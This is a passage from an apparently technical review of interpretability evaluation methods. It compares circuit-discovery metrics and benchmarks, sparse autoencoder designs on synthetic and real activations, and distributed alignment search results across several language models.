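The mask gained 0.16 in CPR, but all of the gain came from GPT-2, where CPR rose from 1.89 to 2.37. CPR barely changed on Qwen in either task. Mondorf and colleagues also chose the mask's settings to minimise CMD minus CPR on validation data, so they were tuning the method to the benchmark's own scores, mainly to CPR, which varies much more than CMD.

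Arad and colleagues find no clear winner among the submissions, because the best method depends on the metric. They report no AUROC on the planted model for any submission, so the leaderboard doesn't show whether the new methods are better at finding true edges.

The shared task also shows that results can fail to carry over from one language model to another. Brunello and colleagues' method, which scores whole paths through the network, had a CMD of 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 but 0.57 in Qwen, not far from random. Nikankin and colleagues discarded edges whose sign was unstable across samples of the data. Their CMD was 0.08 or lower in almost all cases, but it was 0.45 for Llama on multiple choice, where EAP-IG-inputs had 0.14.

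### Why testing one edge at a time can fail

EAP approximates exact edge patching, which tests each edge in turn, so we'd expect the exact method to do better. It does on GPT-2 IOI, with a CPR of 2.30 against 1.85 for EAP-IG-inputs. On Qwen it does worse than EAP-IG-inputs, with 1.21 against 1.63 on IOI and 0.85 against 1.16 on multiple choice.

Edin and colleagues offer a possible explanation for this. In an attention head, the softmax function turns scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose three positions have weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and carry the values 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 1. Suppressing the score of either of the first two positions moves its weight to the other, which carries the same value, so the output stays at 1. Suppressing both moves the weight to the third position and lowers the output to 0. A method that tests one score at a time would therefore wrongly rate both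 positions as unimportant.

Gradients have the same weakness. If a_j is the score of position j, s_j its weight, z the model's output and g_j the rate at which z changes with s_j, then

∂z/∂a_j = s_j Σ_{k≠j} s_k (g_j − g_k).

For the first position in the example, this gives 0.5 × [0.5 × (1 − 1) + 0 × (1 − 0)] = 0. Edin and colleagues call the effect attention self-repair. Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), flattens the attention weights when it computes gradients, so the third position gets some weight and the gradient is no longer zero. GIM also corrects for interactions elsewhere in the network. A temperature setting controls the amount of flattening, and Edin's team developed this part of the method by experiment. They report the best results so far on MIB's circuit track, in a comparison that includes Mondorf's hybrid.

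Planted circuits probably contain less of this redundancy. Gupta and colleagues found that in most InterpBench models, replacing a single typical component of the circuit changed the output every time. If so, a method that tests edges separately would score better on a planted circuit than on a language model, whatever the metric.

### When the worse circuit has the higher faithfulness

CPR and CMD can stand in for AUROC only if better circuits tend to have higher faithfulness. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested part of this assumption by comparing pairs of circuits of equal size. For each circuit S they computed two quantities:

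- F(S), the faithfulness, is the negative Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the output probabilities of the full model and those of the circuit. Higher values mean closer probabilities.
- Q(S) is the share of answers on unseen prompts for which the circuit agrees with the full model. (For one task, it is the share of valid answers.)

Suppose circuit B has a higher Q than circuit W. A reversal, which Geng and colleagues call misranking, occurs when F(W) > F(B). A researcher who relied on faithfulness would then choose the worse circuit.

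For example, suppose the full model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. W gives them 0.49 and 0.51, and B gives them 0.95 and 0.05. The KL divergence is about 0.02 for W and 0.56 for B, so W is more faithful, even though it gives the wrong answer and B gives the right one.

The study covers ten tasks from InterpBench and four language tasks whose circuits researchers had already worked out by hand. Three of the language tasks use GPT-2 Small, and the fourth uses a four-layer attention-only model. Geng's team ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and edge subnetwork probing (the one that learns a mask) 30 times each on every task, which gave 1,680 circuits. They then compared pairs of circuits that the same method found for the same task. The table gives the percentage of pairs with a reversal for three ways of replacing activations outside the circuit: resampling them from another prompt, using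 an average, and setting them to zero.

| Method | InterpBench: resampled | mean | zero | Language models: resampled | mean | zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 7.2 | 10.8 | 29.5 | 15.9 | 23.1 | 44.1 |
| EAP-IG | 2.5 | 2.4 | 5.7 | 24.4 | 46.2 | 37.6 |
| ACDC | 8.4 | 25.6 | 51.9 | 20.6 | 25.2 | 39.9 |
| Edge subnetwork probing | 16.2 | 15.4 | 38.9 | 13.2 | 18.8 | 42.9 |

The result depends heavily on the choice of replacement. For ACDC on InterpBench, the circuit with the higher faithfulness was the worse one in 8.4% of pairs with resampling and 51.9% with zero ablation, although the circuits and their Q values were the same in both cases.

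The rates with resampling are less serious than they look. The rate for edge subnetwork probing is 16.2%, but the average loss in Q is only 0.12 percentage points, or about three of the 2,700 test answers from each InterpBench circuit (100 prompts, nine positions and three resamplings). Nearly all of EAP-IG's InterpBench circuits agree with the full model almost perfectly, so many pairs are probably tied and can't count as reversals. Its low rate of 2.5% therefore doesn't mean that faithfulness is especially reliable for that method.

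Pooled over the four methods, the rate with resampling is 18.0% on language models and 8.7% on InterpBench. Ties may explain part of this gap too, but the average losses are also larger on language models. Changing the formula for faithfulness doesn't help much, since the rate on language models is still 16.4% with the logit difference, which MIB's faithfulness is based on.

Geng and colleagues attribute the reversals partly to "context distortion". The components inside a circuit still receive signals from outside it, and replacing those signals changes what the components compute. To test this, they took 100 reversals that had persisted on new prompts and restored some of the full model's original signals. In 96 cases, they found a restoration that gave the better circuit the higher faithfulness, again on new prompts. They acknowledge that restored signals may carry information that the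 circuit would not compute by itself.

### Does faithfulness identify the true circuit?

Geng and colleagues also made altered copies of each known circuit by swapping some of its edges for others. On the InterpBench tasks, with resampling, an altered copy with a lower Q than the planted circuit had higher faithfulness in at most 9.3% of comparisons. With zero ablation, the rate reached 77.2% on one task and was 71.7% on another, where the altered copies that scored higher had a Q 61 percentage points lower on average. Faithfulness is therefore fairly good at rejecting damaged versions of the true circuit when measured with resampling, but can be very bad at it when measured with zero ablation.

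Telling the planted circuit apart from the circuits that methods find is harder. On all ten InterpBench tasks, the average Q of the EAP-IG circuits equals or exceeds that of the planted circuit. In one task, EAP-IG circuits agree with the full model on 100% of answers and the planted circuit agrees on 97.8%, so choosing the circuit that best matches the model's behaviour would mean choosing the wrong one.

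This is partly because of how Geng's team represented the planted circuits. They kept every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, which in one task increased the number of edges from 30 to 587. EAP-IG could choose the same number of edges based on what best preserved the output. But this also means that Q, the measure used to detect reversals, does not identify the true circuit either. Geng and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their claim to behaviour.

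### The same measure on planted and ordinary models

Geng and colleagues computed Q for both kinds of model, so their results can be compared across the two, unlike MIB's. The table shows the average Q of each method's circuits across tasks, in percent.

| Method | InterpBench (10 tasks) | Language models (4 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 99.9 | 78.8 |
| Edge subnetwork probing | 98.2 | 63.9 |
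| ACDC | 97.9 | 78.7 |
| EAP | 86.7 | 74.6 |

The three training-free methods rank in the same order in both columns, although EAP-IG's lead over ACDC nearly disappears on language models. The learned mask drops from second place on InterpBench, 11.5 points ahead of EAP, to last place on language models, 10.7 points behind EAP.

A few tasks produce most of this reversal. EAP fails badly on two InterpBench tasks, and without them the mask beats EAP there by only 0.4 points. On the language models, the mask fails on the acronym task, scoring 33.1% to EAP's 84.3%. Without that task, it beats EAP by 2.8 points. The mask has the highest average of the four methods on two of the language tasks and the lowest on the other two. Geng's team stopped training the mask after at most 300 updates, so longer training might have helped. The mask's results vary more from task to task on language models than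 on planted circuits, but four tasks are too few to show that learned masks are generally worse on language models.

### Other choices that change the conclusion

Some researchers compare circuits by how much they overlap, but the result can depend on details that papers rarely mention. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers of about 416 million parameters to predict the next step in short synthetic proofs. They compared a dense model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. For each model, they took the ten attention heads with the most connections in the extracted circuit. They then measured the overlap between the two sets with the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either.

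The index was 0.666, which corresponds to about eight shared heads out of ten. However, many heads had equal scores, and the software broke ties in a fixed order, which favours the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, using the same models and extracted circuits, the index fell to 0.028. Overlap between groups of connections was 0.163, close to the random baseline of 0.155.

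Sheng and Fu's ranking of training conditions by circuit size was more stable. It stayed the same when they repeated the extraction or represented attention heads differently. Reproducible results about circuit size therefore don't show that a study found the same components each time.

Similar ties could affect benchmark scores. MIB builds a circuit from a fixed number of the highest-scoring edges, so if many edges have equal scores at the cut-off, their order in the file partly determines the circuit. Ties seem more likely to affect learned masks than gradient methods, because training can push many mask values to exactly 0 or 1.

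A language model may also have no single circuit for a task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed arithmetic problems with questions about which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1, the circuit for arithmetic alone had a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic and −0.17 on the box questions. A circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 and 0.70 because it combined parts of two different mechanisms.

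The same can happen within one task. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, for example with different sentence structures, and found a separate circuit for each variant. Each circuit remained faithful on the other's variant in only 43 of 136 pairs. A planted model has one circuit per task by construction, so a method that always returns a single circuit has an advantage there that it may lose on a language model.

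### How much comes from the metric and how much from the model

MIB's results can't show exactly how much of the change in the methods' order comes from the metric and how much from the model, because both change together. Computing CPR and CMD on the planted model as well would help separate the two. If the methods kept their AUROC order under those scores, the new order on language models would likely be due to the change of model, and if they didn't, to the change of metric.

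The evidence so far points to different causes for different methods. The metric probably accounts for most of mean EAP's fall, since the tests on language models use the replacement whose effect counterfactual EAP estimates. The lower average CMD rank of EAP-IG-activations probably comes from the model and the task. It falls far behind EAP-IG-inputs only on Llama's ARC results, and otherwise trails it only on Gemma multiple choice, by 0.01. For learned masks, the metric matters, and so do the model and task. Mondorf's team trained a mask that is better than EAP-IG-inputs on CPR but slightly worse on CMD for the same models. However, the mask in Geng's study lost its lead over EAP even when the measure stayed the same.

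MIB's use of a single planted model may also explain part of the apparent failure. On that model, EAP-IG-inputs has a slightly lower AUROC than counterfactual EAP (0.71 against 0.73). Gupta and colleagues tested 16 planted models, also using AUROC, and found EAP with integrated gradients well ahead of plain EAP. Geng's team found the same on both planted and language models, using Q. The advantage of integrated gradients over plain EAP therefore seems to carry over in sign, and MIB's planted model looks like the exception. Geng's language models are no larger than GPT-2 Small, but EAP-IG-inputs also has better CMD and CPR than counterfactual EAP in MIB's results, averaged over models of up to 8 billion parameters.

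## Sparse autoencoders on synthetic activations and on language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared five SAE designs on SynthSAEBench, their benchmark of artificial activations with known features. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) had already compared four of these designs on language models. The designs rank similarly in both settings, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso knew the ranking on language models before they published their own.

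### How the benchmark generates an activation

The standard dataset has 16,384 features, each a direction in a 768-dimensional space. The directions start out random, and a short optimisation reduces their overlap. On average, a feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a model the size of Gemma-2-2B would have this much overlap if it represented a billion features.

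Each activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions:

a = Σ c_i d_i + b, with c_i = z_i · max(0, μ_i + σ_i ε_i).

Here d_i is the direction of feature i, b is a fixed offset, and z_i is 1 if the feature fires and 0 if it doesn't. μ_i is the feature's typical strength, σ_i is the spread around it, and ε_i is noise from a standard normal distribution.

Firing frequencies follow a Zipf-like law, in which a few features are common and most are rare, and range from 40% of samples down to 0.05%. To make some features tend to fire together, the generator draws correlated normal numbers, one per feature. A feature fires if its number exceeds a threshold set to give the feature its intended frequency.

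Most features also belong to a hierarchy of 128 trees. Each tree has a root, 4 children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren, for 10,880 features in total. A child can fire only when its parent does, and its strength scales with its parent's. At most one child of the same parent can fire at a time. These rules would make children fire too rarely, so the generator raises their initial firing probabilities.

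The features have no meanings, but invented names make a sample easier to follow. Suppose that "animal" is a root that fires in 10% of samples and has the children "dog" and "bird". Its threshold is about 1.28, because a standard normal number exceeds that value 10% of the time. The generator draws 1.5 for animal, so animal fires. Dog and bird both exceed their thresholds too, but only one may fire, and a random choice picks dog. Animal has a typical strength of 5 and gets 6 in this sample. Dog gets 4, which the generator multiplies by 6/5 because animal is stronger than usual, so its final strength is 4.8. If an unrelated feature, "French", fires at 4.5, the result is

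a = 6 d_animal + 4.8 d_dog + 4.5 d_French + b.

An actual sample has about 34 active features on average, and the SAE receives only the vector a. If an inactive feature has a similarity of 0.15 to animal, the animal feature alone produces a reading of 0.15 × 6 = 0.9 along the inactive feature's direction. Such readings, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call superposition noise, are easy to confuse with weak but real firings.

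### Scoring directions and firings

The SAEs in the comparison have 4,096 latents, a quarter as many as there are features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this width because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) assumes that an SAE of this width learns roughly the 4,096 most frequent features.

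The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how well the latents' directions match the true ones. It pairs each latent with a different feature, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity, and averages the absolute cosine similarity over them:

MCC = (1/n) Σ |w_j · d_i|,

where w_j is the direction of latent j, d_i is the feature paired with it and n is the number of pairs. Suppose the directions of animal and dog are at right angles. Latent 1 points exactly along animal, while latent 2 has a similarity of 0.8 with animal and 0.6 with dog. Pairing latent 1 with animal and latent 2 with dog gives an MCC of (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8. The other pairing would give only (0 + 0.8)/2 = 0.4.

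Firing F1 measures whether latents fire at the right times. It compares each latent with the feature whose direction is closest, which in this example is animal for both latents. Suppose animal fires in 10 of 100 samples and latent 2 fires in 8, of which 6 are correct. Latent 2's precision is 6/8 = 0.75 and its recall is 6/10 = 0.6. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.75 × 0.6 / (0.75 + 0.6), or about 0.67. The benchmark averages F1 over all latents. Since several latents can share a feature, an SAE could have a high F1 and still miss many features. MCC penalises such duplicates.

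### How the designs compare on synthetic data

The five designs differ in how they choose the active latents and in what training minimises.

- The standard L1 SAE adds a penalty on the total size of the latents.
- BatchTopK keeps only the largest latent values across a batch of samples, so that the average number of active latents per sample hits a target.
- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and sets values below it to zero.
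- Matryoshka trains nested groups of latents. The first 128, the first 512, the first 2,048 and all 4,096 must each reconstruct the input without help from the rest. This version also uses BatchTopK.
- Matching Pursuit picks latents one at a time. It takes the one that fits the activation best, subtracts its contribution and repeats the step on what remains.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained each SAE on 200 million samples. They varied L0, the average number of active latents, from 15 to 45 and used five random seeds at each level. No design came close to perfect recovery. Matryoshka had the best MCC and F1, with F1 peaking at about 0.88, but it reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching Pursuit reconstructed them best but scored poorly on MCC and F1. JumpReLU and BatchTopK fell in between and were almost identical on F1 at an L0 of 20 or 25.

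*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found an even wider gap between reconstruction and recovery on a different synthetic dataset. Three of the four designs it tested recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

### Why Matryoshka recovers more features

Matryoshka's advantage probably comes from how it handles hierarchies. If a "dog" feature never fires without an "animal" feature, an ordinary SAE can learn one latent for "dog, including the animal part" and another that fires only on other animals. The reconstruction is just as good with one fewer active latent, but the animal latent doesn't fire on dogs, which researchers call feature absorption.

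In a Matryoshka SAE, the first 128 latents have to reconstruct every sample without the others. They are too few to include a separate latent for every kind of animal, so the error is lower if a general animal latent also fires on dogs. The later latents can then add what is specific to dogs. However, the overall reconstruction is worse, because the early latents can't be trained solely to improve reconstruction by the full set of 4,096.

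The benchmark's dimensions may also favour this design. The trees have 128 roots, 512 children and 2,048 grandchildren, and the three smaller Matryoshka groups have the same numbers of latents. The roots are also the 128 most frequent features, so the smallest group has one latent per root. According to Chanin's description of the dataset, the features outside the trees are the rarest, so the 4,096 most frequent features all belong to trees. Nobody knows a language model's feature hierarchy well enough to match the groups to it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka still had the best MCC and F1 with a deeper hierarchy, but that hierarchy also had 128 roots. Changing the group sizes while keeping the data fixed would show how much the match matters.

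### Why Matching Pursuit reconstructs well with the wrong features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the same features overlap more. As the overlap increased, Matching Pursuit explained more of the variance, but its MCC and F1 fell. The other designs explained less of the variance. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that Matching Pursuit uses the overlap between directions to reconstruct activations without learning the features.

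An exaggerated example shows how this can happen. Suppose that features A and B point along the two axes of a plane and C points halfway between them. When A and B both fire at strength 1, the activation is (1, 1). Its projection is about 1.41 onto C and 1 onto each of A and B, so Matching Pursuit picks C even though C is inactive. Subtracting C's contribution leaves nothing, so training has no error to correct.

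An encoder that computes all its latents at once would also compute 1.41 for C, but it would compute 1 for both A and B. If it kept the two largest values, say those for C and A, the reconstruction would be (2, 1), which is too large. Training can reduce this error by making C less likely to fire when A and B do.

This result is somewhat surprising, because in superposition theory, flexible methods can read features from fewer dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a single linear map needs a number of dimensions nearly quadratic in the number of active features to recover every combination of them. Sparse optimisation, which Matching Pursuit resembles, can succeed with a number that is linear up to a logarithmic factor. However, these guarantees assume that the feature directions are known. An SAE has to learn them, and a flexible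 encoder makes it easier to reconstruct activations with the wrong directions.

### The same designs on real activations

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, with up to 65,000 latents each. They scored them on eight metrics. Matryoshka was the best design on five of these when L0 was between 40 and 200:

- Absorption checks whether a latent for a concept, such as words starting with S, fails on some of the words it should cover.
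- Sparse probing tests how well a few latents, in most of the analysis just one, can classify texts by a labelled concept.
- RAVEL tests whether changing latents can alter one fact and leave related facts alone, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan while it still gives French as the city's language.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether deleting a few latents removes an unwanted cue, such as gender, from a classifier of professions.
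- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether deleting the latents for one class damages only the classifier for that class.

The table compares the designs in the two settings.

| Design | Synthetic data | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | Best MCC and F1, poor reconstruction | Best on five of eight metrics, fifth of seven in reconstruction at L0 below 100 |
| BatchTopK | In between | Best reconstruction at L0 below 100 |
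| JumpReLU | In between, close to BatchTopK | Third in reconstruction at L0 below 100 |
| Standard L1 | Poor on all scores in the test with a deeper hierarchy | Worst reconstruction, and last on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP |
| Matching Pursuit | Best reconstruction, poor MCC and F1 | Not tested |

The agreement weakens above an L0 of 200, where Matryoshka is often no longer ahead and the standard L1 design with 65,000 latents is best at classifying concepts with a single latent. Matryoshka's advantage on SCR also disappears on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the small model's weaker representation of the concepts involved. The loss of the advantage complicates the comparison with the synthetic results, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched the average length of their 768-dimensional vectors to that of Pythia-160M's activations, which have the same number of dimensions.

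The metrics are another source of doubt, because Chanin's audit found SCR and TPP too unreliable to use. With those two excluded, Matryoshka leads on three metrics.

### Matching known patterns is weaker than predicting new ones

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list five patterns from earlier work on language models that also appear in their data:

1. Matryoshka SAEs do best on measures of latent quality despite poor reconstruction.
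2. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but score poorly on SAEBench's metrics, as Chanin had reported in a 2025 post.
3. SAEs are worse than supervised probes at detecting concepts.
4. Raising L0 increases recall but lowers precision.
5. JumpReLU and BatchTopK are about equally good.

SynthSAEBench concludes that performance on its benchmark transfers to SAEs for real language models. The patterns in the synthetic and language-model results agree in sign and roughly in rank order. The sizes of the gains can't be compared, because MCC and firing F1 require the true features, which are unknown in real language models.

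All five patterns were known in advance, and Chanin also co-wrote *SAEBench*. A match with known results is weak evidence because a testbed involves many choices, and some combination of them may reproduce the patterns for the wrong reasons. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they could not know the right number of features or the right amount of correlation and hierarchy. They also tuned JumpReLU's training settings for the synthetic data, which may have helped it keep up with BatchTopK. For Matryoshka, they designed a new auxiliary loss to reduce the number of latents that almost never fire, and it improved the scores, especially at low L0.

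On the other hand, the results do not seem to depend on a particular configuration. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the correlations, firing frequencies and depth of the hierarchy, Matryoshka generally kept its lead on latent quality and Matching Pursuit kept its lead on reconstruction. The main exception was a dataset in which the strength of each feature varied widely, where the standard L1 design had the best MCC. They could not explain why.

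That exception could provide a real test. If feature strengths vary more in some layers of a language model than in others, the L1 design should do relatively better in those layers. Researchers could also use the synthetic data to rank designs that nobody has trained on a language model, publish the ranking, and then train those designs. An easier test would be to extend the synthetic runs to much higher L0 and see whether the L1 design catches up, as it does on Gemma-2-2B for single-latent probing. The Gemma result is already known too, but it is not among the five patterns.

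### What linear features leave out

Every feature in SynthSAEBench is a direction, as SAEs assume, but SAEs still fail on the benchmark. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck must be the SAEs and their training. They are replying to defenders of SAEs, who often respond to failures on language models by saying that features there may not be directions.

Their results support only part of this claim. They show that SAEs can fail even when all features are linear, so nonlinear features aren't needed to explain failure. But the data contain no nonlinear features, so the results can't show how much harm such features do in a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to simulate, and that some concepts may not be linear. For example, a concept could occupy a curved surface in activation space. An SAE design that handled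 such concepts well would not score higher for it on this benchmark, so the ranking of designs could change on real activations even if every synthetic result is correct.

Some of the failure also comes from the SAEs' width, because 4,096 latents can't represent 16,384 features separately. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat this as part of the problem a good SAE should solve, since SAEs for language models also have fewer latents than there are features. Still, the shortage makes it harder to tell whether a given error comes from the SAE's design or from its width.

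### SAEs against supervised probes

A supervised probe is a simple classifier trained on activations with labelled examples of one concept. On the synthetic data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a logistic regression probe for each of the 4,096 most frequent features. The probes had an average F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. The activations therefore contain information about each feature that a linear method can extract. However, the comparison favours the probes, because they had labels for every feature and a threshold tuned to maximise F1, while an SAE latent counted as firing whenever it was above zero.

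Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test on real models in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They used Gemma-2-9B's activations on 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. For each dataset, they selected the latents (usually 16 or 128) whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. SAEs seemed likely to help when labels were scarce or unreliable, because a classifier that starts from a few meaningful latents has less to learn.

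They compared these SAE probes with five ordinary classifiers trained directly on the activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network. In most tests they asked whether adding SAE probes would help someone who picks the best method for each dataset on validation data, so SAEs got no credit for test-set wins that validation scores didn't predict. For example, if an SAE probe had an AUROC of 0.91 on validation data and 0.88 on test data, while the best baseline had 0.90 and 0.89, that person would pick the SAE probe and lose 0.01 in test AUROC.

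With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes did not help on average with as few as two training examples or with very unequal classes. They also did no better than logistic regression when some of the labels were wrong.

They often did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. In one task, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room". The best latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not fire on the French phrase at all.

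Earlier results were more favourable to SAE probes. In a post on the same project, Kantamneni and Engels reported that SAE probes beat the baselines 27% of the time across datasets and training sizes. Researchers at Anthropic found a small advantage for SAE probes on one dataset, using activations from every token instead of only the last. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried a similar method on 60 datasets, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once the baselines could also use all tokens through a learned weighting, so more than half of the apparent wins came from a weak baseline.

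One result does favour SAEs. A single latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, and its predictions differed from many labels in a well-known grammar dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models relabel 1,000 sentences, and their majority vote differed from the original label for 25% of them. On those sentences, the latent was more accurate than logistic regression, although the two were about equally accurate overall. Logistic regression had also revealed the labelling errors, so the SAE was not needed to find them.

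Karvonen and colleagues found that all of their SAEs outperformed probes on the same number of raw residual stream dimensions. But part of this advantage may not depend on learning good features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the random baselines scored 0.69 on sparse probing, compared with 0.72 for trained SAEs.

Supervised probes thus outperform SAEs on both synthetic and real data. The ranking of SAE designs carries over less clearly. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight designs from SAEBench and earlier work on their own datasets. Newer designs, of which Matryoshka was the newest, did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. Matryoshka therefore has a clear lead in firing F1 on synthetic data but not in detecting labelled concepts. One reason may be that a human label need not correspond to one of the model's features, whereas in SynthSAEBench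 each label does by construction.

### The 2026 reply concerns steering

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*, defend SAEs against a different criticism. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) had found in *AxBench* that SAEs scored below simple baselines on steering, which means changing a model's activations to make it write about a chosen concept. A language model rates each text from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives 0.

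Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that poor descriptions of the latents, written by language models, had hurt the SAEs' results. They instead matched latents to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. A latent matched the tag "baseball" if it fired often on posts with that tag and rarely on other posts. They removed rare tags and latents with little effect on the output, kept the 50 best matches per site, and chose a separate steering strength for each latent.

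With these labels, SAEs on Gemma-2-9B came close to LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights, and matched it at several sites. They still scored below prompting, which asks the model to include the concept. The improvement is substantial, but Jørgensen and Hansen also changed the set of concepts. They kept only those for which the SAE had a well-matched latent, whereas a user normally starts with a concept and needs a latent for it. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, probably because those labels were simpler. The LoRA score came from *AxBench*, so it was based on different concepts.

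The reply doesn't answer Kantamneni and colleagues, because it never compares SAEs with supervised probes on detection. The two findings are compatible, since a latent can fail to activate on many instances of a concept and still push the model towards that concept when its activation is increased. SynthSAEBench can't test steering, because its activations don't feed into a network and changing them has no effect on any output.

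## Fitted methods on networks with random weights

A trained method can score well on an ordinary model either because the model has learned the structure that the method reports or because the optimiser has found a pattern that it could find in almost any network. The random-weight control helps to distinguish these cases, because any score above chance on an untrained copy of the network must come from the fitting, the architecture or the input data.

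Suppose a fitted method scores 0.90 on a trained model and its baseline scores 0.70, while on a random network they score 0.65 and 0.55. The method leads by 0.20 on the trained model and by 0.10 on the random network, which has no learned structure, so fitting alone could explain about half of the lead on the trained model. It may explain less, because a method that can fit a spurious pattern in a random network may rely on real structure in a trained one. For the same reason, a high score on the random network doesn't show that the method found nothing real in the trained model. Even equal scores on the two networks can have different causes, so it takes a further test to tell whether the method found real structure.

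### How distributed alignment search works

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues developed, tests whether a network computes a particular intermediate variable. Mueller and colleagues use the carried digit in addition as an example. For 17 + 25 the carry is 1, and for 30 + 47 it is 0. Someone who adds 17 and 25 but takes the carry from the other sum gets 32 instead of 42. If a language model also uses a carry, replacing the part of its activation that holds the carry should make it answer 32 too. DAS searches for that part in five steps:

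1. The researcher writes down an algorithm for the task, picks one of its variables, and picks a layer and token position where the network might store it.
2. DAS rotates the activation vector h at that place into new coordinates, z = Rh, where R is an orthogonal matrix (one that preserves lengths and angles). It reserves the first k coordinates for the variable.
3. The network runs on a base input and a counterfactual input. DAS copies the first k coordinates of the counterfactual run into the base run, rotates the result back with h′ = Rᵀz′, and lets the base run continue.
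4. Gradient descent adjusts R until the network's output matches what the algorithm gives after the same swap. The network's own weights don't change.
5. On new pairs of inputs, the researcher counts how often the two outputs match. This share is the interchange intervention accuracy.

A network with two neurons shows why the rotation matters. It takes two pairs of shapes and should output "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. Let p be 1 if the first pair matches and −1 if it doesn't, and let q be the same for the second pair. Suppose the neurons' values are h = (p + q, p − q), and the next layer outputs "yes" when the first value is further from zero than the second.

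In the base input both pairs match, so h = (2, 0). In the counterfactual neither pair matches, so h = (−2, 0). The answer is "yes" both times. If we replace the base input's p with the counterfactual's, then p = −1 and q = 1, and the algorithm answers "no". But copying the first neuron's value from the counterfactual gives h = (−2, 0), and copying the second's gives h = (2, 0). The network answers "yes" in both cases, so neither neuron holds p by itself.

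After a rotation of 45 degrees, the base activation has coordinates (1.41, −1.41) and the counterfactual has (−1.41, 1.41). The first coordinate now depends only on p. Copying it from the counterfactual into the base gives (−1.41, −1.41), which rotates back to (0, −2), and the network outputs "no" as predicted.

### DAS on ordinary language models

The causal-variable track of MIB compares DAS with simpler ways of choosing what to swap. One learns a mask over individual neurons, and another learns the same kind of mask over the latents of published SAEs. Both masks are fitted to the algorithm's predictions, as DAS is, so DAS and the neuron mask are both trained methods. Only the baseline that swaps the whole vector has nothing to fit.

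The table shows interchange intervention accuracy in percent. Mueller and colleagues report each variable's average over layers, and the table averages those over the variables of each task. For the two question-answering tasks, the variables are the correct option's position and letter. For RAVEL, they are a city's continent, country and language.

| Task | Model | DAS | Neurons | SAE latents | Whole vector |
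|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Gemma-2 | 87.0 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 52.5 |
| Multiple choice | Llama-3.1 | 84.0 | 71.0 | 65.0 | 61.5 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen-2.5 | 81.0 | 53.5 | – | 38.5 |
| ARC (easy) | Gemma-2 | 82.0 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 53.0 |
| ARC (easy) | Llama-3.1 | 81.0 | 77.0 | 64.5 | 57.5 |
| RAVEL | Gemma-2 | 65.0 | 55.3 | 54.7 | 47.7 |
| RAVEL | Llama-3.1 | 61.0 | 57.7 | 54.3 | 49.3 |
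| Addition (carry) | Gemma-2 | 31.0 | 33.0 | 32.0 | 30.0 |
| Addition (carry) | Llama-3.1 | 52.0 | 52.0 | 41.0 | 35.0 |

DAS beats neurons on 16 of the 18 combinations of variable and model behind this table, with an average lead of 9.7 points. SAE latents beat neurons on only one of the 16 combinations where both have results, and they score 6.4 points lower on average. The track also covers IOI in GPT-2 Small, where the score is a squared error, so lower is better. DAS has an error of 1.93 for the subject's position, compared with 2.05 for neurons, and 2.19 for its identity, compared with 2.23.

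SAE latents may score below neurons on the multiple-choice task partly because there is too little data. The published SAEs have far more latents than the model has neurons, so the mask over latents has more values to fit from the same data, and the task provides only about 100 examples. But SAE latents also score 9 to 14 points below neurons on ARC, which has thousands of questions, so a shortage of data is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

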